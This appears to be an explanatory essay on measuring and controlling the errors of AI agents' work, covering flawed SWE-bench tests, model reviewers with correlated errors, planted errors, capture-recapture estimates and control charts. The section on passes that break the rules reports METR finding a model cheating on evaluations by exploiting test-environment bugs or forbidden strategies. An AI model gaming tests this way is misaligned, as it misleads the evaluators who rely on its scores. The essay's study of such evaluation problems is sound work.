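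Researchers studying companies mostly have to use later repairs to infer what reviewers missed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, at one firm that had told its programmers to double their output. After an AI-written change, the same programmer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The programmers who used AI were busier, and after adjustment the difference was 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found mostly insignificant differences in how often agents' and people's changes led to later bugs. These results suggest that agents' code is not much worse than people's by the time it has passed review, but they don't show whether reviewers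 caught many errors or there were few to catch.

### Tests that reject good work and pass bad work

An automated test is also a form of inspection, with its own detection rate and false rejection rate. Fatigue and deference don't change its results, but a mistake in the test affects every item it checks.

The best-studied tests belong to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent reads a description of a problem and writes a patch (a change to the code), which then has to pass tests that the agent hasn't seen. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers screen out unfair problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the problems, in which at least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

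Most of the flaws made the tests reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. For example, one test passes only if the patch contains a function called "get_annotation", so a patch that fixed the bug but used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what was described. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, while its tests cover three.

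The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and unfair tests can cause such failures. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and did not check the other 362. Choosing problems this way also made it hard to find tests that accept bad patches, because those tests would rarely cause a model to fail.

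Tests also often pass faulty patches. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted the results of SWE-ABS, a stricter set of tests that other researchers had written for the same benchmark. It rejected 2,682 of 14,446 patches that had passed the original tests, or 18.6%. This is the share of errors among accepted patches. The share of all errors that the original tests caught also depends on how many bad patches they rejected. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 74 pass, 14 of them wrong. If the 26 that failed were all wrong too, the tests caught 26 of 40 errors, or 65%.

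OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken. Software engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken. The engineers were also more likely to notice tests that checked too little, which they chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

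The best models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. In some of those cases, weak tests may have accepted wrong patches.

Tests that an agent writes for its own work deserve extra scrutiny. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, AI-written tests that run and pass are worse at detecting faults than tests written by people.

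### Patches that maintainers wouldn't merge

For a study published in March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four people who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five models, the most recent from 2025. METR didn't tell them that an AI had written any particular patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for the maintainers' inconsistency.

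To measure that inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. They rejected the other 32%, much as See's inspectors rejected 35% of the good parts. With so few patches, the maintainers' true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 46%. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. This assumes that the maintainers reject good patches by agents as often as good patches by people.

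Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests could not measure. The tests rarely failed valid work in this study. When maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems, they found valid work among them for only one problem.

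The agents METR tested had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a person usually revises a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents can't satisfy maintainers.

### Passes that break the rules

A score also depends on how evaluators treat a pass that an agent obtained by cheating. In June, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

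| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them robust. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

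An invoice that passes every check but doesn't match the supplier's document is still wrong for the manager. An error rate based only on failed checks would count it as correct, so the agents would look better the more often this happened.

### Models as reviewers

Shen and colleagues gave their model reviewers each patch with the original request, the rest of the program and tools for running their own tests. The reviewers were not given the official fix, the scoring tests or any messages from the agent that wrote the patch. They also had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the fix.

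Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches to Django, a framework for building websites. The models ran at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. All the patches had passed the original benchmark tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, using the stricter SWE-ABS tests and their own checks.

| Model | Wrong patches caught, low effort | Wrong patches caught, high effort |
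|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% |

Across all 810 reviews, the models caught 41% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.15, compared with about 1.42 for See's inspectors. The models were also much more likely than the inspectors to accept doubtful work. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has an AI review every change, so they had little reason to understate what such reviewers can do.

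The patches were a hard sample, because the original tests had already removed the obvious failures. The labels are also uncertain. The researchers changed 11 of the 90 when they rechecked them, and for 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the request may not have required what the stricter test checks. A reviewer who accepted one of those 32 may have been right. If they are excluded, the study no longer supports its finding that high effort catches more errors.

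Even a mediocre reviewer can be worth having if it is cheap, and Opus reviews cost under nine cents each on average. About 17% of the Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stricter ones. Of 1,000 patches that pass the original tests, 167 would be wrong, and Opus at high effort would catch about 92 of them. If it also rejected 9% of the sound patches, or about 75, the share of wrong patches among those it accepted would fall from 17% to 9%. But a person would have to look at all 167 rejected patches, and almost half of those rejections would be mistaken.

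Models can lack expertise too. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested models on sets of five short functions, each with one planted bug. Some bugs violated only an industry convention, such as an insurance calculation that treats every year as 365 days. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and on how well hidden the convention was. Five functions are far too few for a precise estimate, but lack of expertise is a plausible explanation for the missed bugs. A model can't apply a company's own rule, such as booking courier fees under postage, unless somebody has supplied it.

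Tests on only a few cases are a poor way to choose between reviewers. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared four review set-ups on eight cases and found that the design could hardly detect a difference. If one reviewer beats another on five cases and loses on none, a standard two-sided test still puts the probability of such a lopsided result by chance at 6%. Getting below the usual 5% threshold would take at least six wins and no losses.

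People also have to decide which of a model's findings are real. According to *Vibe Coding*, AI is weaker at this than at finding bugs. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that the models had read the papers' code, which human reviewers seldom open. But one expert who thought a finding was correct couldn't be certain, because they hadn't read all the code. Another checked a finding by asking Claude Code, which helps only if Claude Code doesn't make the same mistake as the AI reviewer.

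### Reviewers with the same blind spots

As with human inspectors, two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors together miss 9% if their misses are independent, and 30% if they miss the same errors. Of the day's 30 wrong invoices, they would miss about three in the first case and nine in the second. They can miss even fewer if they check different things. For example, a program that checks sums and a clerk who checks account codes might each miss 30% of the errors but never the same ones, so together they would catch them all.

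Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

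These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, and measure how often they chose the same wrong answer. They matter most when a model judges an answer by comparing it with its own. Suppose the judge would also be wrong on half of the questions that an agent gets wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the judge approves 30% of the agent's errors, compared with about 17% if the answers matched only by chance. In the study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. They underrated more accurate ones, because a judge with the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake.

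Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. They started from an older measure,

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, the measure is 0.09/0.18, or one half. Goel's version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and takes into account how much probability each model gives to each answer.

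Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39, and every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for each model's accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, though on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. A company that has a different model mark the work may therefore still get a biased judge. The researchers also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable.

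Both studies tested models that are now old, and used exam-style questions instead of agents' work. A reviewer that runs its own tests may share fewer errors with the agent than one that answers from memory. The manager can check this by trying reviewers on invoices whose correct entries she already knows. Suppose her clerks catch 21 of 30 errors. A model that catches 15 of the 30, including seven of the nine the clerks missed, would be a better second reviewer than one that catches 24 but only three of those nine. The first would raise the total caught to 28, and the second to 24.

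## Estimating the errors that review missed

When the manager tests reviewers on invoices whose correct entries she knows, she learns how well they do on those invoices, but not how many errors they have left in the work that has gone out. She can't count errors that nobody has found, but she can estimate their number by planting some errors herself and seeing what share the reviewers find, or by having two people review the same work and comparing their findings.

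### Planting known errors

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces defect seeding, or planting errors, to Harlan Mills of IBM. Mills proposed it in 1972 to estimate how many defects software testers had missed.

It works on documents too. Take the agent's report on whether to open a shop in Lyon, with its 400 figures. Before an editor checks them, the manager changes 20 correct figures to wrong ones. The editor finds 15 of the planted errors, and also 30 errors that the agent made. If the editor found the same share of both kinds, the number of errors the agent made is

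30 × 20/15 = 40,

and 10 of them are still in the report. (So are five planted errors, which the manager has to put right before the directors read it.)

The estimate assumes that both kinds of error are equally easy to find. If the editor finds a share a of the planted errors and a share b of the agent's, the estimated total will on average be b/a times the true total. Suppose the editor finds 75% of the planted errors but only 50% of the agent's, perhaps because a planted figure looks out of place. The 30 agent errors the editor found are then half of 60, so 30 remain in the report instead of the estimated 10.

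Briand and colleagues cite a textbook by Musa and others, according to which this usually happens because people find seeded defects much more easily than natural ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports results more favourable to seeding. The researchers took 17 programs that different people had written for the same job and made 408 versions with one planted error each, which occasionally corrected a natural error. They measured difficulty by how long a program ran before it failed. Both planted and natural errors ranged from easy to very hard to expose, so the researchers concluded that the two kinds were about equally difficult. The evidence seems too weak for that conclusion, since two groups can both range from easy to hard and still have different averages.

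Twenty planted errors also give a rough estimate at best. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's method. An editor who finds 15 of the 20 could have a true detection rate from about 51% to 91%. Even if the planted errors are perfectly realistic, the agent may have made as few as 33 errors or as many as 59.

### Comparing two reviewers

The other method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If half of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. Similarly, if half of the errors that one reviewer finds were also found by another, the other reviewer probably found about half of all the errors.

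Suppose two editors separately check the Lyon report, with no errors planted in it. One finds 24 errors and the other finds 20, including 12 that the first also found.

| | Second editor found it | Second editor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First editor found it | 12 | 12 |
| First editor missed it | 8 | unknown |

The first editor found 12 of the second editor's 20 errors, or 60%. If the two work independently, the first editor should also have found 60% of the errors that the second missed. Those came to 12, so the second editor missed 20 errors in all, and the first editor missed eight of these. The same reasoning gives a general formula. If n1 and n2 are the numbers that each editor found, m is the number in common and N is the total, then m/n2 should be about equal to n1/N, so

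N = n1 × n2/m = 24 × 20/12 = 40.

The editors know of 32 errors between them, which leaves eight that both missed.

With small numbers this formula tends to give too high a total, and it gives none at all if the editors have no error in common. The statistician Douglas Chapman corrected it to

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1,

which gives 39.4 for the Lyon report. The standard error of Chapman's estimate is roughly

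√[(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))],

or 4.6 errors here. The total could therefore plausibly be anything from 32, the number already found, to about 48. On a short document the estimate is hardly usable, because it depends on one or two shared findings. If one editor finds five errors and the other finds four, the results are:

| Errors in common | Simple formula | Chapman's formula |
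|---|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate | 29 |
| 1 | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

False findings inflate the estimate. If each editor of the Lyon report also marks six correct figures as wrong, and they mark different ones, the simple formula gives 30 × 26/12, or 65 errors. Somebody has to confirm each finding before counting it and decide when two comments describe the same error. Both tasks are easy for a figure or an invoice, but much harder for a weak argument.

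### When reviewers notice the same errors

The more serious problem is that reviewers' findings aren't independent, because some errors are easier to notice than others. Almost all reviewers will notice a total that is ten times too large and miss a sales figure from the wrong year.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of easy and hard defects, that 30 of the 40 errors are easy and ten are hard. Each editor has a 90% chance of finding an easy error and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. On average each finds 28 errors, and they have 24.4 in common. The formula gives

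28 × 28/24.4 = 32.1.

Together the reviewers found 31.6 errors, and the estimated number they missed is about half an error. They actually missed 8.4, nearly all of them hard to find. Their findings overlapped mostly because they caught the same easy errors, so the large overlap does not prove that the review was thorough.

The estimate can also be too high. If one editor checks mainly the prices and the other mainly the population figures, they will find few of the same errors, however well they do. Even if together they found every error in the report, the formula would still give a large number of missed errors.

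### Tests on software documents

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992, when Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs published results from 13 inspection meetings, most of which had found between 20 and 50 defects. Inspectors searched each design separately before they met, and the researchers used the overlap in the defects they found to estimate how many remained. The researchers had no document with a known number of defects to test the method on, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. According to Briand and colleagues, the estimates matched the inspectors' intuition. This isn't strong evidence, because the inspectors' intuition may also leave out defects that are hard to see.

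Briand and colleagues could compare their estimates with the known number of defects. They used data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in which software professionals searched for defects in requirements documents. The documents were 16 to 27 pages long and contained 15 to 29 known defects. People had made these mistakes when they originally wrote the documents, and the experimenters had put them back. Some had first been found only in later stages of development. Six to eight people inspected each document. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more from these inspectors and calculated what each team would have estimated.

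The estimates were mostly too low. For teams of two inspectors, the typical estimate from the three steadiest methods was 36% to 52% below the true number, and for teams of three it was about 28% to 34% below. Some other methods came closer on average but were occasionally far off, and one estimate for a team of three was 15 times the true number.

With four or more inspectors, the best methods were typically within 5% to 16% of the truth. These methods allow some defects to be harder to find than others. Briand and colleagues recommend at least four inspectors and a method called the jackknife, which relies on the defects that only one inspector found. In its simplest form, the jackknife estimate for k inspectors is

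defects found + (k − 1)/k × defects that only one inspector found.

If many errors were each found by only one reviewer, there are probably others that nobody found. The jackknife uses the number of errors found only once to estimate the total, but its estimate can still be too low. For example, if four editors check a report with 30 easy and ten hard errors, they find about 33 on average, and the jackknife estimate is about 36 instead of 40. Biologists, who use the same method to estimate animal populations, usually recommend at least five rounds of trapping, and preferably seven or ten. Each round corresponds to one reviewer.

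A manager whose past estimates were typically 45% too low could correct the next one by multiplying it by 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Briand and colleagues tried this with teams of two and three. The scaling corrected the estimates on average, but it also multiplied their random variation by the same factor, and the results for single documents were often still more than 20% out. A much simpler method, asking inspectors what share of the defects they thought they had found, did well in another study they cite. The median error of those guesses was zero, though that doesn't rule out large errors in both directions.

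Few companies will pay four people to read the same document. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, argue that two can be enough if the company uses the estimated number of defects only to decide whether to inspect again. Suppose a document has 30 defects, the inspectors have found 20, and the company wants them to find at least 57%, the average for software inspections in one review of the literature. If the estimate is 20% too low, the company will think there are 24 defects and that the inspectors have found 83% of them. They have actually found 67%, but that is also above 57%, so the company is still right to stop.

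El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations of inspectors' skill and defects' difficulty. Chapman's formula led to the most accurate decisions overall about whether to inspect again, and did better than the usual practice of never doing so. However, they set a fairly low standard, 57% or 70% of defects found. In the example with easy and hard errors, two editors find 79% of the errors, but the formula gives an estimate of 98%. A manager who wanted 70% would still make the right decision, but one who wanted 90% would send the directors a report with eight wrong figures.

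Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues report in *Estimating the number of components with defects* that capture-recapture and similar methods worked quite well in a case study, and that a team can use them on a new system without past data. In the study closest to document review, Wohlin and colleagues had readers look for spelling and grammatical errors in a text. The estimates were again too low. They improved, though not enough, when the researchers made separate estimates for the errors that many readers had found and those that few had found.

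### Planted threats at airports

Airport security routinely tests screeners with planted errors. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software then tells screeners who stop the bag that the threat was artificial, and notifies those who let it pass that they missed it. Each result goes into the screener's record.

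The main benefit is being able to measure detection rates. Real bombs are so rare that a screener might work for an entire career without seeing one, so nobody could calculate a rate from real cases. The manager has the same problem with forged supplier invoices, since her staff might see only a couple of dozen a year. As with all seeding, though, if the projected images look slightly artificial or the same ones keep appearing, screeners will learn to recognise them, and their scores will overstate how well they detect real bombs.

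Planted threats should also improve screeners' attention, because inspectors tend to miss more when targets are rare. If screeners behave like the inspector in the earlier table on rare defects, raising the frequency of threats from one bag in 1,000 to one in 100 would more than double the share they find, with a few more false alarms. The immediate feedback should help too. It is hard to establish how large these effects are at real checkpoints, because airports don't know how many real threats screeners miss, which is also why they plant artificial ones.

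If planting does make people more alert, the measured rate applies only while the planting continues. A manager who plants errors during one week a month will learn how well her clerks do in that week, and they may do worse in the other three. She should plant a few errors every day instead.

### Planting errors among the invoices

The best errors to plant are those the agents have made before, especially those that came to light after the invoice had passed review. The defects in the NASA documents were of this kind. If a supplier once complained that the agents had booked a credit note as a bill, the manager can repeat that mistake on another credit note. If she invents errors, her clerks would probably think of them too, so they would be too easy to catch.

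She then has to keep the planted errors out of the accounts. She starts with an invoice that two people have confirmed as correct, which also prevents a planted error from cancelling a real one. She puts the error into a copy and sends that for review while holding back the original. A register that the clerks can't see lists every copy, and the payment system blocks payment of anything on it. At the end of each day, somebody checks that all the copies are gone. The clerks should know that she plants errors, but not which invoices contain them.

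Suppose that clerks review every invoice for ten working days, and the manager plants 40 errors of each of three types among the 10,000 real invoices. Each wrong invoice contains one error. The results might look like this:

| Type of error | Planted errors found, of 40 | Real errors found | Estimated real errors | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 36 | 180 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong amount | 32 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
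| Wrong account | 16 | 28 | 70 | 42 |

The clerks found 232 wrong invoices and missed an estimated 68. If the manager had ignored the error types, she would have used a single detection rate of 70% and estimated that the clerks had missed 99. That rate is too low for these invoices because most of the real errors are wrong dates, which the clerks find easily, but only a third of the planted errors are. It would also have hidden the most useful result, that wrong accounts make up well over half of the missed errors. She could show the clerks the purchase order beside each account code and see whether they find more of next month's planted errors.

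The estimate of 42 is rough, because finding 16 of 40 is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from 25% to 57%. The clerks could have missed as few as 21 wrong accounts or as many as 85. Planting four times as many errors would roughly halve the uncertainty in the detection rate. This adds little work under full review, where reading the 120 copies took six of more than 500 hours. It adds proportionally more if the clerks read only fifty invoices a day. The manager could then plant two or three errors a day, so reaching 120 would take nearly ten weeks. In return, she could correct her estimate of the agents' error rate by dividing the rate the clerks report by the share of planted errors they find.

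She should revise these estimates as complaints come in. If suppliers report 15 wrong amounts from those ten days, when the table allows for only six, the planted amounts were probably too easy to catch. She can use the 15 that got through as models for the next round of planted errors.

The same procedure can be adapted to other agent work with small changes. A software team can plant an old bug in a copy of a change and block that copy from being merged. For a one-off report, the manager can alter some figures in the editor's copy and keep a list of the correct ones. It is much harder to plant a realistic flaw in the report's reasoning, because the editor might argue, perhaps correctly, that it isn't a flaw.

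### Models as extra reviewers

Model reviewers are cheap enough to run four or more times, but repeated runs of one model don't solve the problem that Briand's team found with small groups, because every run can miss the same errors. Suppose that an agent's work contains 40 errors. In any run, the model has a 90% chance of finding each of 25 errors and no chance of finding the other 15, because it lacks the company's rules. After four runs it has found practically all of the 25, nearly all of them more than once. Both the two-reviewer formula and the jackknife then give a total of about 25, because neither can count an error that no reviewer had any chance of finding.

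Using models from several companies should help somewhat, though different models also tend to make the same mistakes. An estimate based only on models is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

A clerk and a model are probably a better pair, but the manager can't assume that they are independent. In the earlier example with 30 known errors, the formula gives a higher estimate of missed errors for the pairing that missed fewer. The clerks caught 21 errors. The model that complemented them well caught 15, including eight that the clerks also caught. The formula gives 21 × 15/8, or about 39 errors in total, which implies that the clerks and this model missed 11, when they missed only two. The other model caught 24, including all 21 that the clerks caught. The formula then gives 24 errors in total, which implies that the clerks and this model missed none, when they missed six.

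She can use planted errors to tell which of these cases she is in. If the clerks and the model overlap on far more planted errors than chance would predict, she should treat the capture-recapture estimate for the real invoices as a minimum. A person also has to confirm each error the model reports before anyone counts it, because a mistaken rejection would otherwise look like a real error that only one reviewer found.

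## Whether agent error rates are stable enough to control

The manager can use planted errors to estimate how many invoices the agents got wrong last month. That estimate is a guide to next month only if the process is stable, which she can check by plotting the daily error rate.

### Common and special causes

A process gives different results from one day to the next even when nobody changes it. Shewhart attributed this variation to many small causes that are always present, now called common causes. A special cause is an identifiable event, such as a broken tool, that adds to the variation.

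The two kinds need different responses. When a special cause appears, someone should find the event behind it and undo it. When only common causes are at work, there is no event to find, and the error rate will fall only if somebody changes the process itself. For the invoice agents, the causes might divide like this:

| Source of variation | Kind of cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model's random choice of words | Common | Add checks or voting to the workflow |
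| Ordinary differences in how hard invoices are | Common | Improve the instructions or source data |
| A new model version | Special | Compare it with the old one, and start a new record |
| A tool failure, such as an order search that times out | Special | Repair the tool and rerun the affected invoices |
| Changed instructions | Special | Correct them or restore the old ones |
| A new kind of input, such as invoices from another country | Special | Send them to people until the team has tested the agents on them |

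Some special causes are hard to see from inside the company. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists several that can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code, including new model versions and changes to the documents a system searches.

A special cause becomes a common one if it stays long enough. The supplier's form with two dates was a special cause on the day the supplier introduced it. After a few months, its 20 errors a day are part of the 3% and won't stand out on a chart of the overall rate. The engineer will find them only by sorting several weeks of errors by supplier.

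### The funnel experiment

Deming used a funnel and a marble to show what happens when people treat common causes as special ones. Someone drops the marble through the funnel onto paper and tries to get it to stop on a target. It never stops in quite the same place twice. Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* lists Deming's four rules for aiming. The first is to point the funnel at the target and leave it there.

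To compare the rules, consider only the marble's left-right position. Suppose it stops at a random distance e from the point below the funnel, where e has mean zero and variance σ². Under the first rule, the results also have variance σ².

The second rule sounds more conscientious. If the marble stops 3 cm to the right of the target, move the funnel 3 cm to the left of where it was. After a first drop that misses by e₁, the funnel sits at −e₁, so the second marble stops at e₂ − e₁. Every later result is also the difference between two random errors, with variance

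σ² + σ² = 2σ².

Correcting each error has doubled the variance. The other two rules are worse. Under the third, the funnel goes on the opposite side of the target from the last marble, at the same distance, and the results swing from side to side by growing amounts. Under the fourth, the funnel goes directly above the spot where the last marble stopped, and the results wander away from the target. In both cases the variance after n drops is nσ², so after 100 drops the typical miss is ten times as large as it would be if nobody had moved the funnel.

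An engineer who rewrites the agents' prompt after each failure may be following the second rule. Suppose the prompt sets how doubtful an invoice must be before the agents refer it to a clerk. The engineer tells the agents to be more cautious after a bad invoice gets through, and less cautious after a clerk complains about a needless referral. Agents that copy their own latest entry for a supplier are following something like the fourth rule, because one wrong account code becomes the model for the next entry.

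Rewriting the prompt after a bad day will often seem to work. If reviewers check 200 invoices a day and the error rate is a steady 3%, about one day in 12 will have ten or more errors by chance. An engineer who rewrites the prompt after each of those days will see fewer than ten errors the next day 92% of the time, even if the new wording does nothing. A rewrite may also do harm, since it affects all the invoices that the agents were getting right. InfoQ (2026) reports that one of the prompt changes behind Claude Code's problems that spring reduced quality by 3%, and that Anthropic's tests were too narrow to detect it.

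The funnel is not an argument against ever adjusting a process. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, points out that industries with continuous processes have controlled them by constant adjustment for decades, with excellent results. The difference is that their disturbances tend to last. If ρ is the correlation between one disturbance and the next, the second rule gives a variance of

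2σ²(1 − ρ),

which is lower than σ² whenever ρ is above one half. The form with two dates is a lasting disturbance of this sort, and the engineer should certainly fix it. He should be slower to respond to a single wrong account code that he can't reproduce.

### Limits for a p-chart

The manager needs a way to tell an ordinary bad day from one with a special cause. The usual tool for error rates is the p-chart. She plots the share of each day's sample that is wrong and compares it with limits calculated from past days.

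Suppose her staff review n invoices a day, and each one is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A single invoice counts as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent invoices add, so the number wrong has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number by n to get a proportion divides the variance by n². The standard deviation of the daily error rate is therefore √(p(1 − p)/n), and the conventional limits lie three of these on either side of the average:

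p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

At p = 3% and n = 200, the standard deviation is 1.2 percentage points and the upper limit is 6.6%. That is 13.2 invoices, so 14 errors in a day are a signal. With 50 invoices a day the limit is 10.2%, and six errors are a signal. The average number of working days before the first signal is:

| True error rate | 50 reviewed a day | 200 reviewed a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (a false alarm) | 270 | 320 |
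| 4% | 69 | 32 |
| 6% | 13 | 3 |
| 9% | 3.4 | 1.2 |

With either sample, she would get about one false alarm a year. If the error rate doubles, she would find out in about three days with the larger sample, instead of 13 with the smaller one. The earlier rule of investigating at five errors in fifty would detect the doubling in under six days, but it would give a false alarm about every 60 days.

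The chart is slow to show a small rise because it treats each day separately. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up small differences over many days until they are large enough to act on. For 200 invoices a day, the manager could keep a running total, adding each day's errors minus seven and resetting it to zero whenever it would go negative. At a 3% error rate, the agents average six errors a day and the total stays low. At 4%, they average eight and the total climbs by about one a day. If she investigates when the total reaches 13, she will notice the change after roughly 12 days instead of 32, with about as many false alarms.

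A p-chart can also miss improvement. At 200 invoices a day, the lower limit is below zero, so no single day can show that the agents have improved. The limit becomes positive only when n exceeds 9(1 − p)/p, or 291 invoices. Many charts therefore also signal when a long run of days falls on the same side of the average.

### Three faults at Anthropic

A model's provider can also have trouble seeing such changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse in August and September 2025.

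On 5 August, Anthropic's routing began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August sent many more requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. A user whose first request was misrouted was likely to reach the same server again, so a few users were badly affected while most noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message misrouted.

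The second fault, on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third arose when a change to how Claude selects tokens exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable token. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its benchmarks didn't detect the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's routing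 change. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

The first of these faults would have been hard to detect on the manager's chart too. If a similar fault spoiled 0.8% of her invoices, the error rate would rise from 3% to about 3.8%, and with 200 reviews a day a p-chart would take nearly 50 working days to signal. If the fault spoiled 16% of invoices, the chart would signal the same day.

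Detecting small differences takes large tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 87%, a company would have to run about 1,800 separate tasks on each version. One independent tracker of Claude Code ran 50 programming tasks a day from a benchmark, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points if roughly half succeed. On Hacker News, one of the benchmark's co-authors advised running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. The tracker's author agreed there that the daily figures were not very useful and weekly ones were better, but said larger samples were expensive. A member of the Claude Code team confirmed that a fault had appeared on 26 January and that Anthropic had reversed it on the 28th, before a weekly average could have shown much.

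### The same task, several times

An agent may do the same task differently each time, even without a fault or an update. A model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Even with random sampling turned off, results can vary with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office-like tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. For each pair of runs, he counted the tool calls that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from one to get a similarity score. The average score was 0.87 for the sequence of tools but only 0.69 for the details the agents gave those tools, such as dates and search terms. Vague requests lowered the second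 score to 0.52.

Tasks with the steadiest tool sequences succeeded 90% of the time, and the others 61%. Variation in the details of the calls had no clear effect. Yagubyan suggests using the sequence as an easily measured sign of reliability, but part of the link comes from his scoring, which marked a run as wrong if it left out a required tool. The sequence is also a poor sign for invoices, because the account code is one of those details, and an agent that books a cost to the wrong account calls the same tools in the same order as one that gets it right.

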